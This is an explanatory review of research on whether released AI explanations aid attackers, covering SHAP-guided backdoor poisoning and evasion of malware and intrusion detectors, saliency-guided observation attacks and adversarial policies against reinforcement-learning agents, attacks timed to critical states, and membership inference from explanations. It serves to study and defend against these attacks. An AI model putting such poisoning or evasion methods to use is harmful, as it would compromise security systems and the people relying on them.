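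In that test, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that a general-purpose tool could change reliably in real Windows programs, and the attack was weaker when limited to those. When they ran marked files in an isolated environment, all the harmless files kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still behaved maliciously.

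In these experiments, the attacker computed the SHAP scores without any company releasing an explanation, using the detector itself, a substitute model trained on similar data, or queries alone. With the 17 features, marks chosen using a substitute reduced accuracy on marked malware to about 55% for one type of detector and 57% for another. Marks chosen from queries reduced it to about 45% for the first type. Computing SHAP scores from queries took a lot of computer time, which an attacker could save if the company published them. Apart from denying attackers that saving, withholding explanations would do little to prevent this attack.

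These results don't show how much SHAP itself contributed. The main experiments compare several ways of using SHAP with each other, but not with a mark made from randomly chosen features. Decision-tree detectors also have simpler built-in measures of which features matter, and an attacker might do nearly as well with those.

Knowing which features matter also helps the defender. Severi and colleagues tested a method that looks for unusual files. It found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it examined all the features. When it examined just the 32 most important, it found all 6,000 in the two simpler versions of the attack, but also threw out 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files. It found only about 200 in a third version, which used combinations of values that occur together in ordinary software.

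More recent work has mostly focused on evading detectors already in use. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) describes an attack on a detector built from a language model. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on a small dataset and 94% of the time on a larger one. The attacker had full access to the detector and could compute any explanation directly.

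Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, attacked a system that classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. They looked for a single change that would disguise most malicious traffic while keeping related features consistent. If the change affects the number of packets, for example, the attack recalculates any average that depends on it. They report that the attack was stronger when it used feature attributions to decide where to concentrate the change than when it used no explanations. But this attacker also had the model's parameters and gradients, so the improvement isn't evidence about the risk of releasing explanations.

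An attacker who can only send queries is more realistic. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025) describes such attacks on several detectors in a real network environment. The attacks achieved high evasion rates, and the traffic remained malicious.

High evasion rates are hard to interpret without knowing how well a simpler attack would do. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares ways of evading malware detectors across more than 350,000 attack evaluations. In one test, where the attacker practised on the same kind of detector as the target, random changes fooled the target 91% of the time, so an explanation could have raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points.

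## Does knowing what an agent attends to help an attacker mislead it?

Unlike a classifier's decisions, an agent's decisions affect the situations it faces next. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in the video game Pong. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and uses its policy to choose an action. The action changes the state and may earn a reward, such as a point. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over the whole game, usually counting later rewards less than immediate ones. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy, the values or both.

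An attacker gains little by making an agent take any wrong action, because many wrong actions don't affect how well it does. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end without losing the point. Causing wrong actions that matter depends partly on when the attacker acts and partly on what the attacker changes. A saliency map could help the attacker choose what to change.

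### How researchers make saliency maps for agents

One method takes the gradient of the agent's output with respect to each pixel, as with a classifier. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the resulting maps hard to interpret and introduced another method. For each point on the screen, they blur a small area around it, give the altered frame to the agent's network, and measure how much the scores for the available actions change:

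$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u(I) - u(I'_{ij})\|^2$$

Here $u(I)$ is the list of action scores for frame $I$, and $I'_{ij}$ is the same frame with a blur around the point $(i,j)$. A second map, made the same way, shows how the blur changes the network's estimate of the state's value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists a third approach, which builds an attention mechanism into the agent's network and displays the weights it gives to different parts of the image.

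Suppose a Pong agent scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 0.5, and takes the action with the higher score. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 1.5, so the agent moves down instead. Each score has changed by 1, so the saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring the scoreboard raises both scores by 2, so the saliency is ½(2² + 2²) = 4, but the agent still moves up. The scoreboard looks four times as important as the ball, although only blurring the ball changes what the agent does.

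An agent's map shows only that altering the highlighted regions changes the network's output, though researchers often say the agent "attends" to those regions. The map doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell, because the formula squares the changes.

Greydanus and colleagues blurred every fifth point in each direction, producing 256 altered frames for an 80 by 80 image. The method needs only the network's outputs, so an attacker who can send frames to the agent and read its action scores can map what the agent attends to without the operator's help.

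### Changing what the agent sees

Some attackers can alter the victim's observation directly. Others can only act in the same environment, as an ordinary player would, but they can choose actions that the victim responds to badly.

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can alter the observations of only one agent in a team of five. The team plays StarCraft II, a strategy game, against five opponents. Each agent observes 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

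The attacker first uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that would hurt the team most if the victim took them. It then changes the victim's observation until the victim's network selects one of those actions. The attacker chooses which features of the observation to change by computing a saliency map from the network's gradients. The map scores pairs of features because changing one feature is rarely enough. Features such as the victim's health tend to raise or lower the values of all the actions together.

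Suppose raising one feature slightly adds 3 to the target action's value and 4 to the combined value of the other actions. Raising a second feature lowers these values by 1 and 6, respectively. Neither feature passes the attacker's test alone, since each moves both values in the same direction. Raising both features adds 2 to the target action's value and subtracts 2 from the others' combined value. The pair's saliency is 4, the product of these two changes, ignoring the minus sign. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pair, recomputes the map and repeats.

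The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The victim left its teammates, hid until the opponents had almost beaten them, and then walked towards the opponents to be killed.

Most of this damage came from having one unreliable team member, however it came about. When Lin and colleagues simply made the victim act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games. Saliency helped the attacker bring about bad actions with smaller changes to the observation. The closest comparison is with an attack that repeatedly moves every feature a little in the direction of its gradient. Both attacks aimed for the action that the victim's network valued least:

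| Attack | Team's win rate | Loss of team reward (normally 20) | Average total change to the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the most salient pairs | 0% | 9.78 | 6.34 |
| Change every feature | 7.33% | 8.36 | 20.37 |

The last column adds up the changes to all 96 features, which favours an attack that concentrates on a few of them. A defender looking for a sharp change in any single feature might find the saliency attack easier to spot.

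The comparison also doesn't measure the risk of releasing a map, because both attackers had the victim's parameters and computed the gradients themselves. The formula for pairs uses a signed gradient for every action's value. A blur map like the one Greydanus and colleagues introduced couldn't replace those gradients, because it contains no signs and combines all the actions into one number. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the parameters could estimate the gradients from queries or train a copy of the victim. With 96 features, estimating the gradients once would take fewer than 200 queries.

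The strongest observation attacks in the later *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use the same two-step design. They learn which action to cause, then use gradients to find the change to the observation that causes it. One advantage is that learning which action to cause is easier than learning the change directly, because an agent usually has far fewer actions than its observation has features.

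### Finding influential pixels without a map

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, tested an attacker who has no map and no gradients, and can only submit frames and read the probability of each action. The attacker uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidate solutions by selection and random variation:

1. The attacker creates ten candidates, each naming one or more pixels and a new brightness for each.
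2. The attacker tries every candidate on the agent and scores it by the probability of the best alternative action minus the probability of the agent's original choice.
3. If any score is positive, the agent has changed its action and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the best two candidates, fills the group with combinations and random variations, and tries again, up to a limit of 400 trials per frame.

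Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained by four common algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut every agent's reward by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut one agent's score from 10,000 to zero. On most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer ruined the agents' play almost completely. The attacks also left many frames unchanged. One Breakout agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7 after changes to an average of six well-chosen frames.

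An attacker doesn't need a saliency map to find influential pixels, but a released map might make the search faster. An attacker who makes their own blur map needs 256 queries, well over half the number the search allows per frame. The saving would be smaller over a whole game, because the pixels that worked on one frame sometimes worked on the next without another search. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compared the same search with and without a released map, so their results can't show how large the saving would be.

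### Misleading an agent by playing against it

To alter a game's image, an attacker would usually have to break into the server that runs it. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies an attacker who just plays the game. The attacker trains their own agent, the adversary, to beat a victim whose policy stays fixed. The victim observes the adversary's position and movements, so the adversary can influence the victim through its own behaviour.

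An earlier attack by Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary only to win. Wu and colleagues added a second goal, which is to make the victim change its action a lot in response to a small change in what it observes:

$$L_{\text{win}} + \lambda\,\big(\|\hat a - a\| - \|\hat o - o\|\big)$$

$L_{\text{win}}$ is the ordinary training goal, $a$ and $o$ are the victim's next action and observation if the adversary behaves as before, and $\hat a$ and $\hat o$ are the next action and observation if the adversary behaves differently. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts at each moment.

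The attacker doesn't have the victim's parameters but can see its observations and actions. The attacker trains two networks on this data, one that imitates the victim's policy to predict its action $\hat a$ and another that predicts its next observation $\hat o$.

The explanation sets the weight. At each step, the attacker takes the gradient of the imitation network to see how much each observed feature influences the victim's action. The attacker then removes everything from the observation except the features that describe the adversary, scales those by their influence, and checks how far the predicted action moves. If it moves by $I$, the weight is

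$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + I}$$

before a final rescaling. If the victim would do almost the same thing on the basis of the adversary alone, $I$ might be 0.25 and the weight 0.8. If the victim is responding mainly to something else, $I$ might be 4 and the weight 0.2. The adversary therefore learns to vary its behaviour at moments when the victim is responding to it.

Wu and colleagues tested this on two games. In one, built with the physics simulator MuJoCo, a humanoid robot tries to run past another that blocks its way, and the adversary controls the blocker. The other game was a version of Pong. They trained each adversary from eight random starting points:

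| | Earlier attack | Attack guided by explanations |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, average win rate | 50% | 60% |
| MuJoCo, training iterations to win half the games | 20 million | 11 million |
| Pong, average win rate | 90% | 100% |
| Pong, training iterations to win half the games | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

The attack differs from the earlier one in both its second goal and its use of explanations. To separate their effects, Wu and colleagues kept the second goal in the MuJoCo game and changed only how the attacker weighted that goal. The adversary won about 50% of games with a constant weight, no better than the earlier attack. It won about 40% with weights from randomly generated explanations and about 60% with weights from real ones. Three gradient methods gave about the same result.

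This is fairly good evidence that the explanation caused the ten-point gain in that game, but the constants tested ranged only from 0.01 to 0.08, while the explanation could produce weights of up to 1. A larger constant might have worked better, although the poor result with random explanations suggests that the size of the weight wasn't the main reason for the gain.

Even so, the operator would have gained almost nothing by withholding explanations. The attacker computed them from the imitation network, and win rates stayed about the same when Wu and colleagues used the victim's real network instead, which is where a released explanation would come from. This might not hold in games where players can't see each other's observations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would then have to infer the victim's observations before training the imitation, and a released explanation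 could be worth more.

Wu and colleagues also tried to protect the victims by retraining them on games against the adversary. The retrained victims beat it more than 95% of the time in both games. But against an ordinary opponent, they won only 16.3% of the time in MuJoCo and 41.4% in Pong. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened because the retraining included no ordinary opponents. They propose retraining against a mix of both kinds of opponent, but had not yet tested this.

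Work from 2026 doesn't settle how much a released saliency map would help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues attacked an intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning, but their attacker had full access to it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, uses saliency maps to study how attacks shift the regions that influence an agent's policy.

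### How far can attackers and overseers trust the maps?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents with the help of saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the state of a game and making new maps.

In Breakout, a saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed considerably, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached.

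The Amidar maps also highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the drop varied with the alteration. The score's saliency hardly changed. The map correctly identified a place where tampering could hurt the agent, but it did not show which kind of tampering would hurt most.

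Other tests raise doubts about how faithfully the maps reflect the network. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the learned parameters of agents' networks with random ones, layer by layer. A faithful map should change considerably each time. Randomising the output layer changed the blur maps less than it changed maps from a very similar method that covers regions instead of blurring them. Huber and colleagues also warn that many agents' outputs mix the value of the current state with the value of each action. A region can therefore be salient because it affects how good the whole situation looks, as the scoreboard did in the Pong example, without affecting the agent's choice.

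It isn't clear whether more faithful explanations guide stronger attacks. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that they do, but its evidence comes from attacks that choose when to act. Wu and colleagues found no difference in attack strength between three gradient methods, although earlier research had found that the methods differ in accuracy.

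Inaccurate maps are probably a bigger problem for overseers than for attackers. An attacker can try altering each highlighted region and needs only one that works. An overseer who decides that an agent is safe because its map highlights sensible things could be wrong without finding out. Checking a map's accuracy takes experiments like those of Atrey and colleagues, but most studies still make maps for one agent in a few situations and judge them by eye, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

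The maps can still reveal faults that aren't visible in an agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that gave away an expert player's move. These agents played as well as normal ones, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly showed that the agents trained this way relied on the extra pixels. Among 31 students who compared two Breakout agents, the share who correctly identified the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. An attacker with the same maps would learn which pixels to change.

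## Can explanations of critical states help an attacker choose when to strike?

An attacker who can interfere with an agent for only a few moments needs to know which moments matter, and a policy summary built from critical states lists them.

### The same moments, chosen for viewers and for attackers

The HIGHLIGHTS policy summary shows people the states with the largest gap between the highest and lowest action values. A year before it appeared, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had used a very similar measure to time an attack. (They are a different group from the one that attacked the StarCraft team.) Their attacker alters the agent's observation only in states where

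$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a) \ge \beta$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. If the agent's network produces action values instead of probabilities, the attacker converts them with

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant that Lin and colleagues set to 1.

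Suppose a Pong agent has three actions. When the ball is far away, they are worth almost the same. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, only moving up saves the point:

| State | Value of up | Value of stay | Value of down | HIGHLIGHTS gap | Attack trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Ball about to pass | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

HIGHLIGHTS would put the second state in its summary. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore the first state and strike in the second.

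If an agent has only two actions, the trigger always rises with the gap, so the two measures rank states in the same order. With more actions, they can disagree. Action values of 5, 5 and 0 give a gap of 5 and a trigger of 0.49, while values of 4, 0 and 0 give a smaller gap of 4 but a larger trigger of 0.95. An attacker who can only make the agent act at random should prefer the second state, because two of its three actions are bad, but an attacker who can choose the action would do more damage in the first.

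### How few steps does an attacker need?

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on five Atari games. Whenever the trigger passed the threshold, the attacker computed a small change to the image that made the agent's lowest-ranked action its highest-ranked one. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the agents' rewards as much as attacking every step.

This shows that most steps aren't worth attacking, but not how much the trigger helped, because the comparison was with attacking every step rather than a random quarter of them.

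Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of steps much further. Their attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then uses it to look ahead:

1. At each step, the attacker predicts where the game will be a few steps later if nobody interferes.
2. The attacker lists the wrong actions the agent could be made to take over the next one or two steps, and predicts where each would lead.
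3. The attacker compares the two predictions using a measure of danger. For a driving agent, this is the car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. If one of the wrong actions would increase the danger by more than a threshold, the attacker strikes. Otherwise, the attacker waits for the next step and repeats the process.

Two steps were enough to make the agent miss the ball in Pong and Breakout. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, a single step usually caused a collision or loss of control. Sun and colleagues also trained an attacking agent that learns when to strike and which action to make its target take, without being given a definition of danger. It needed three steps in the two Atari games and between one and five in four robot-control tasks.

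They present this as an improvement on the earlier attack's 25%. But in their own tests, Lin and colleagues' rule needed only six steps in Pong (9% of the steps) and five in Breakout (4.5%). Looking ahead therefore saved an attacker three or four steps in the Atari games.

The difference was much larger in the driving game, where the 2017 rule needed about 80 steps out of 400. That rule tended to strike while the car was on a straight road. The agent strongly preferred one action there because it could earn a lot of reward, but a brief mistake did little harm. The moments that mattered were near a corner, where the car was unstable. (The 2017 rule can't handle continuous steering, so for this comparison Sun and colleagues trained a driving agent that chooses from a fixed set of steering positions, and ran both attacks on it.)

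A policy summary based on action values might have the same weakness. A state can have a large gap between its action values because one action earns much more reward than another, even if no action would be disastrous. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash would have to work out which highlighted states were dangerous.

### Learning which steps decided the game

The 2017 rule needs the agent's action probabilities or values. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, introduced an explanation method that needs only recordings of the agent's games and their results. It learns to predict the result from the recording, then checks which time steps the prediction relied on:

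1. A neural network reads each game and produces a short numerical summary of every time step, $h$, and of the whole game, $e$.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process turns each time step into a single number, $f_t$. It assumes that similar steps in similar games should have similar numbers, and measures similarity by $\alpha_t^2 k(h,h') + \alpha_e^2 k(e,e')$. The function $k$ is largest when two summaries are identical.
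3. A weighted sum of these numbers, $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_T f_T$, predicts the result.
4. The size of each weight $w_t$ is the importance of time step $t$.

A given time step has the same weight in every game, so the explanation identifies important times in a game. It might show that steps 60 to 75 usually decide the result, whatever is happening in them. The same steps can matter across games because an agent's games tend to start in similar states and unfold in similar ways.

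Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead found critical states by experiment. They leave the agent unchanged and train a second network, the mask, to interfere with it:

1. At each step, the mask sees the current state and decides whether to leave the agent alone or replace its action with a random one.
2. The game continues with whichever action results.
3. Training adjusts the mask so that the agent's total reward stays as close as possible to what it would have earned without interference.
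4. In many of the games, the mask also earns a bonus for interfering more often, so that it doesn't simply leave the agent alone.
5. After training, the states in which the mask is least likely to interfere are the critical ones.

In Pong, the mask learns that it can interfere while the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, but not while it is approaching. Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by 5.2% on average and 15% at most.

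The mask is trained to keep the agent's reward the same, not to increase it. This matters when the agent plays badly, because a mask trained to increase the reward would replace the agent's worst mistakes with random actions and then mark those moments as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tested this alternative on four weaker agents, and its explanations were less faithful.

### What the timed attacks achieved

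Guo and colleagues used EDGE to explain 2,000 games that an agent had won and picked the 30 time steps that were most often critical. They then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. Its win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points in Pong. In two games between simulated humanoid robots, the win rate fell by 35.1 points for a runner trying to get past a blocker (You-Shall-Not-Pass) and by 43.5 points for a penalty taker (Kick-And-Defend).

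They ran the same attack with four other ways of finding important steps. In Pong, these reduced the win rate by only 20 to 30 points. In the robot games, the best of them came within about two points of EDGE, a gap too small to show which is better with three runs of each experiment.

A simpler rule did nearly as well in Pong. The supplement to *EDGE* reports a test in which the attacker chose steps using Lin and colleagues' trigger, which relies on the agent's action probabilities. With ten steps, this reduced the win rate by 50.3 points, compared with 61.9 for EDGE. With 30 steps, the reductions were 62.3 and 65.5 points. An attacker who could read those probabilities would therefore have gained little from EDGE unless they were limited to a few steps.

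Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack with StateMask, making the agent act randomly in 10% of the steps. They compared it with EDGE and with two methods that use the agent's own value estimates. LazyMDP subtracts the average action value from the highest one. Value-max simply picks the states with the highest value. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell:

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP | Value-max |
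|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

StateMask did best in every game, although the StarCraft II results varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for Value-max, but HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between action values and is much closer to LazyMDP. If HIGHLIGHTS behaves like LazyMDP, an attacker who used its ranking would be less effective than one who used StateMask but could still cause a lot of damage.

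The choice of steps mattered less when the attacker could interfere more often. When it could interfere at 30% of steps, all four methods reduced the StarCraft II agent's win rate by 97 points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the reduction was 61.9 points for StateMask, LazyMDP and Value-max. Critical states are most useful to an attacker who can interfere only rarely, because of limited access or the risk of detection.

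These results seem to support the claim in the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues that more faithful explanations guide stronger attacks. But the usual test of faithfulness for these methods is almost the same experiment as the attack. Researchers find the longest unbroken run of critical steps in a recorded game, make the agent act randomly during it, and measure how much the reward changes. A method that scores well on this test should also produce a strong attack. The attack is harder in one way, because the chosen steps must also be critical in new games.

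### Is random timing nearly as good?

Neither the EDGE paper nor the StateMask paper, including their supplements, compares its attack with one that interferes equally often at random moments, so some of the 84.9-point drop could come simply from making the agent act randomly 10% of the time. Timing may matter a great deal in Pong, though, because interfering in 10% of the steps at the moments Value-max chose had almost no effect.

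Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, did include random timing. They trained a mask like StateMask's, but with the opposite goal of reducing the agent's reward as much as possible while interfering in a limited number of states. They then compared how often the agent failed when it acted randomly in those states and in the same number of randomly chosen states:

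| Task | No interference | Random moments | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo between humanoid robots | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Merging onto a highway | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving a highway | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Interfering in critical states raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points, while interfering at random moments raised it by only 3 to 6. The gap was at least 20 points in every task. Because the two attacks differed only in timing, this is the clearest evidence that knowing when to strike is by itself useful to an attacker.

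### When the attacker can't control the agent's actions

In the tests of EDGE, StateMask and random timing, the researchers replaced the agent's action with a random one. An attacker who could do that to a real car or robot would have little need for a subtle attack. Jiang and colleagues also studied a more realistic attacker, who can influence the victim only by playing against it or driving near it.

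In their attack, ARCS, the language model GPT-4o first writes four possible reward functions for the attacking agent, which trains briefly with each. GPT-4o then reviews the results, picks the best function and writes four more. After four rounds, the attacking agent trains fully with the best function. In the sumo task, for example, the chosen function rewards the attacker for staying upright and for unbalancing its opponent. The language model only designs rewards, and the separately trained mask finds the critical states.

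The attacking agent then trains further with a bonus of

$$(\Delta A - \Delta O)\,(1 - m)$$

where $\Delta A$ is how much the attacker's behaviour changes the victim's next action, $\Delta O$ is how much it changes the victim's observation, and $m$ is the mask's output, which is 0 in a critical state and 1 elsewhere. This is close to the second goal that Wu and colleagues gave their adversary, except that here the attacker earns the bonus only in critical states.

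This extra training raised the attack's success rate by three to seven percentage points across the six tasks, and raised the success rates of two earlier attacks by four to eight. These small gains may not all come from knowing the critical states. Jiang and colleagues compared each attack before and after the extra training, so some of the improvement could come from training for longer, or from a bonus that would have worked equally well in every state.

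The much smaller effect makes sense because an attacker who can override the victim's action only has to pick the right moment, while an opponent also has to find an action that will lead the victim to make a mistake at that moment. A list of critical states doesn't include those actions.

### Using critical states to repair an agent

An agent's developers can use the same information to improve it. Guo and colleagues collected games the agent had lost, used EDGE to find the critical steps, and replayed each game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. If a replay ended in a win, they stored the states and the new actions in a table. The repaired agent follows the table whenever it reaches one of those states, and otherwise plays as before.

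This raised the win rate by 2.8 points in Pong, 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend. Less faithful explanations could make the agent worse. In Pong, three of the four alternatives lowered its win rate, by up to 3.7 points. Replaying each Pong game 20 times raised the gain to 4.8 points, but replaying it 30 times reduced the gain to 0.8. The same state can occur in both winning and losing games, so an action that turns one loss into a win may also turn a win into a loss.

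Cheng and colleagues instead returned the agent to the start of the critical steps and let it continue training from there. The gains were still small:

| Game | Drop in win rate when attacked | Rise in win rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 points | 1.9 points |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 points | 2.4 points |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 points | 0.5 points |

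One reason for the imbalance is that a strong agent has little room to improve. The Pong agent already won about 91% of its games, so no repair could have added more than about nine points. The gain of 1.9 points means it won about a fifth of the games it would otherwise have lost. Cheng and colleagues didn't try to repair the StarCraft II agent because it was already nearly perfect.

This can't be the whole explanation. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, three different attacks each lowered the runner's win rate by 61.9 points, which suggests that it originally won about 62% of its games and lost all of them under attack. If so, the repair could have added up to 38 points, but it added only 2.4. Damaging an agent is probably easier than repairing it because most random actions in a critical state are bad, whereas a repair requires a good one.

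Weaker agents gained much more. Repair added 13.6 points for a half-trained Pong agent, 37.6 for Connect 4 and 69.0 for Breakthrough, another board game. But the Breakthrough agent still gained 65.8 to 68.8 points when the starting points came from other explanation methods, so most of its improvement probably came from the additional training rather than the choice of starting points. Cheng and colleagues also warn in their 2025 survey that agents repaired in this way can easily overfit, getting better at the critical states they practise on but not at the game as a whole. A later method by the same group mixes critical states with ordinary starting positions to avoid this.

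Guo and colleagues used EDGE to study a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass that kept losing to an adversary trained to confuse it. The adversary would deliberately fall over, and the runner would then fall too. Hiding the adversary from the runner at the steps EDGE identified as critical raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 percentage points, the largest defensive gain. Using other explanation methods to choose the steps raised it by 8.5 to 25.4 points. The experiment didn't test hiding the adversary at random steps or throughout the game, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on finding the right moments.

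### Would a published summary help an attacker?

In the experiments by Lin, Sun, Guo, Cheng, Jiang and their colleagues, the attackers all calculated for themselves when to strike. None of the experiments tested an attacker who had a published policy summary or any other explanation released by an operator. The survey by Cheng and colleagues urges researchers to consider the security implications of making explanation systems public, but the attacks on deployed agents that it cites all use explanations the attackers computed themselves. The danger from published summaries is plausible, but these experiments don't measure it.

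How much a summary would help an attacker depends on what they can already do. Someone who can read the agent's action probabilities during a game can calculate Lin and colleagues' trigger at every step, and would learn almost nothing from a few published clips. An attacker who can only record games could use EDGE, but would need a lot of recordings, since Guo and colleagues trained it on 21,500 to 31,900 games per agent. The survey also describes Deep State Identifier, a 2023 method that, like EDGE, finds critical states by learning to predict results from recorded games.

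StateMask needs no access to the agent's parameters or value estimates, but the attacker must be able to replace the agent's actions in thousands of practice games. Training took 20,000 steps for Pong, 20 million for You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million for StarCraft II. Jiang and colleagues' mask seems to need similar control, although the attacker they describe can't change the victim's actions. A published list of critical states would most help an attacker who has neither a simulator nor a large collection of recordings, because they couldn't easily produce their own list.

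That attacker would still have to recognise the critical states as they occur. HIGHLIGHTS produces only a handful of short clips, and an attacker would have to watch them and generalise to new games. In some cases the attacker would learn little from the clips. Anyone who has played Pong knows that the dangerous moment is when the ball reaches the paddle. The critical states that StateMask found in one Connect 4 game were the opening move and the last two moves before the win, which an experienced player might have guessed. An attacker would learn more from a summary of an unfamiliar system, such as one that controls an industrial process.

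How much an explanation helps an attacker also depends on its form. EDGE's weights refer to numbered time steps, so an attacker who had them would only need to keep track of the time step to know when to strike. A trained StateMask network would be even more useful, since it can rate how critical each new state is as it arrives. An operator who wants people to understand an agent can show them selected clips without releasing the weights or the network.

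## What can explanations reveal about the people in the data?

When a service releases explanations, it can compromise the privacy of past customers whose records helped train the model and of the people whose cases the explanations describe. The second group may never have been in the training data. A lender could therefore remove every trace of its past customers from the model and still expose a new applicant if an attacker obtains that applicant's explanation.

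### How explanations differ for training records

Models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones, and membership inference looks for signs of this. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, looked for it in the variance of a feature attribution:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average score. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance is below some threshold.

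The logistic model with weights 2 and −1 shows why this can work. Its gradient is the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$. When the model gives a record a probability of 50%, the gradient is (0.5, −0.25) and the variance is 0.28. At 99%, the gradient shrinks to about (0.02, −0.01) and the variance to 0.0004. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model more often gives them probabilities near 0 or 1, where gradients are smaller.

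An attacker who can see the model's probabilities has little need for the gradient. When Shokri and colleagues combined the explanation with the probabilities and the model's error on the true answer, the attack did no better than with the most informative of the three alone. The explanation's variance is therefore most useful against a service that hides its probabilities and returns only a label and an explanation.

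Half of the records in each test were training records, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The gradient attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. It failed on the Adult income data and on records of diabetic patients, as did attacks that used the model's error. Those models had memorised very little. The Adult model was 85% accurate on both old and new records, while the Texas model was 98% accurate on its training records and 52% on others. The gradient attack also failed on two sets of images because the variance differs so much from one image to the next, even though those models had memorised a lot.

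To choose a threshold, the attacker can train shadow models, which imitate the target using similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so they can see how explanations for those records differ from explanations for other records. With three shadow models, Shokri and colleagues did almost as well as with the best possible threshold.

### Distance to a counterfactual

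If training pushes the decision boundary away from training records, those records should also be farther from their counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with a single counterfactual per person. Their stronger attack uses shadow models to estimate what distances are normal for people outside the training data, then flags anyone whose distance would be unusual for that group.

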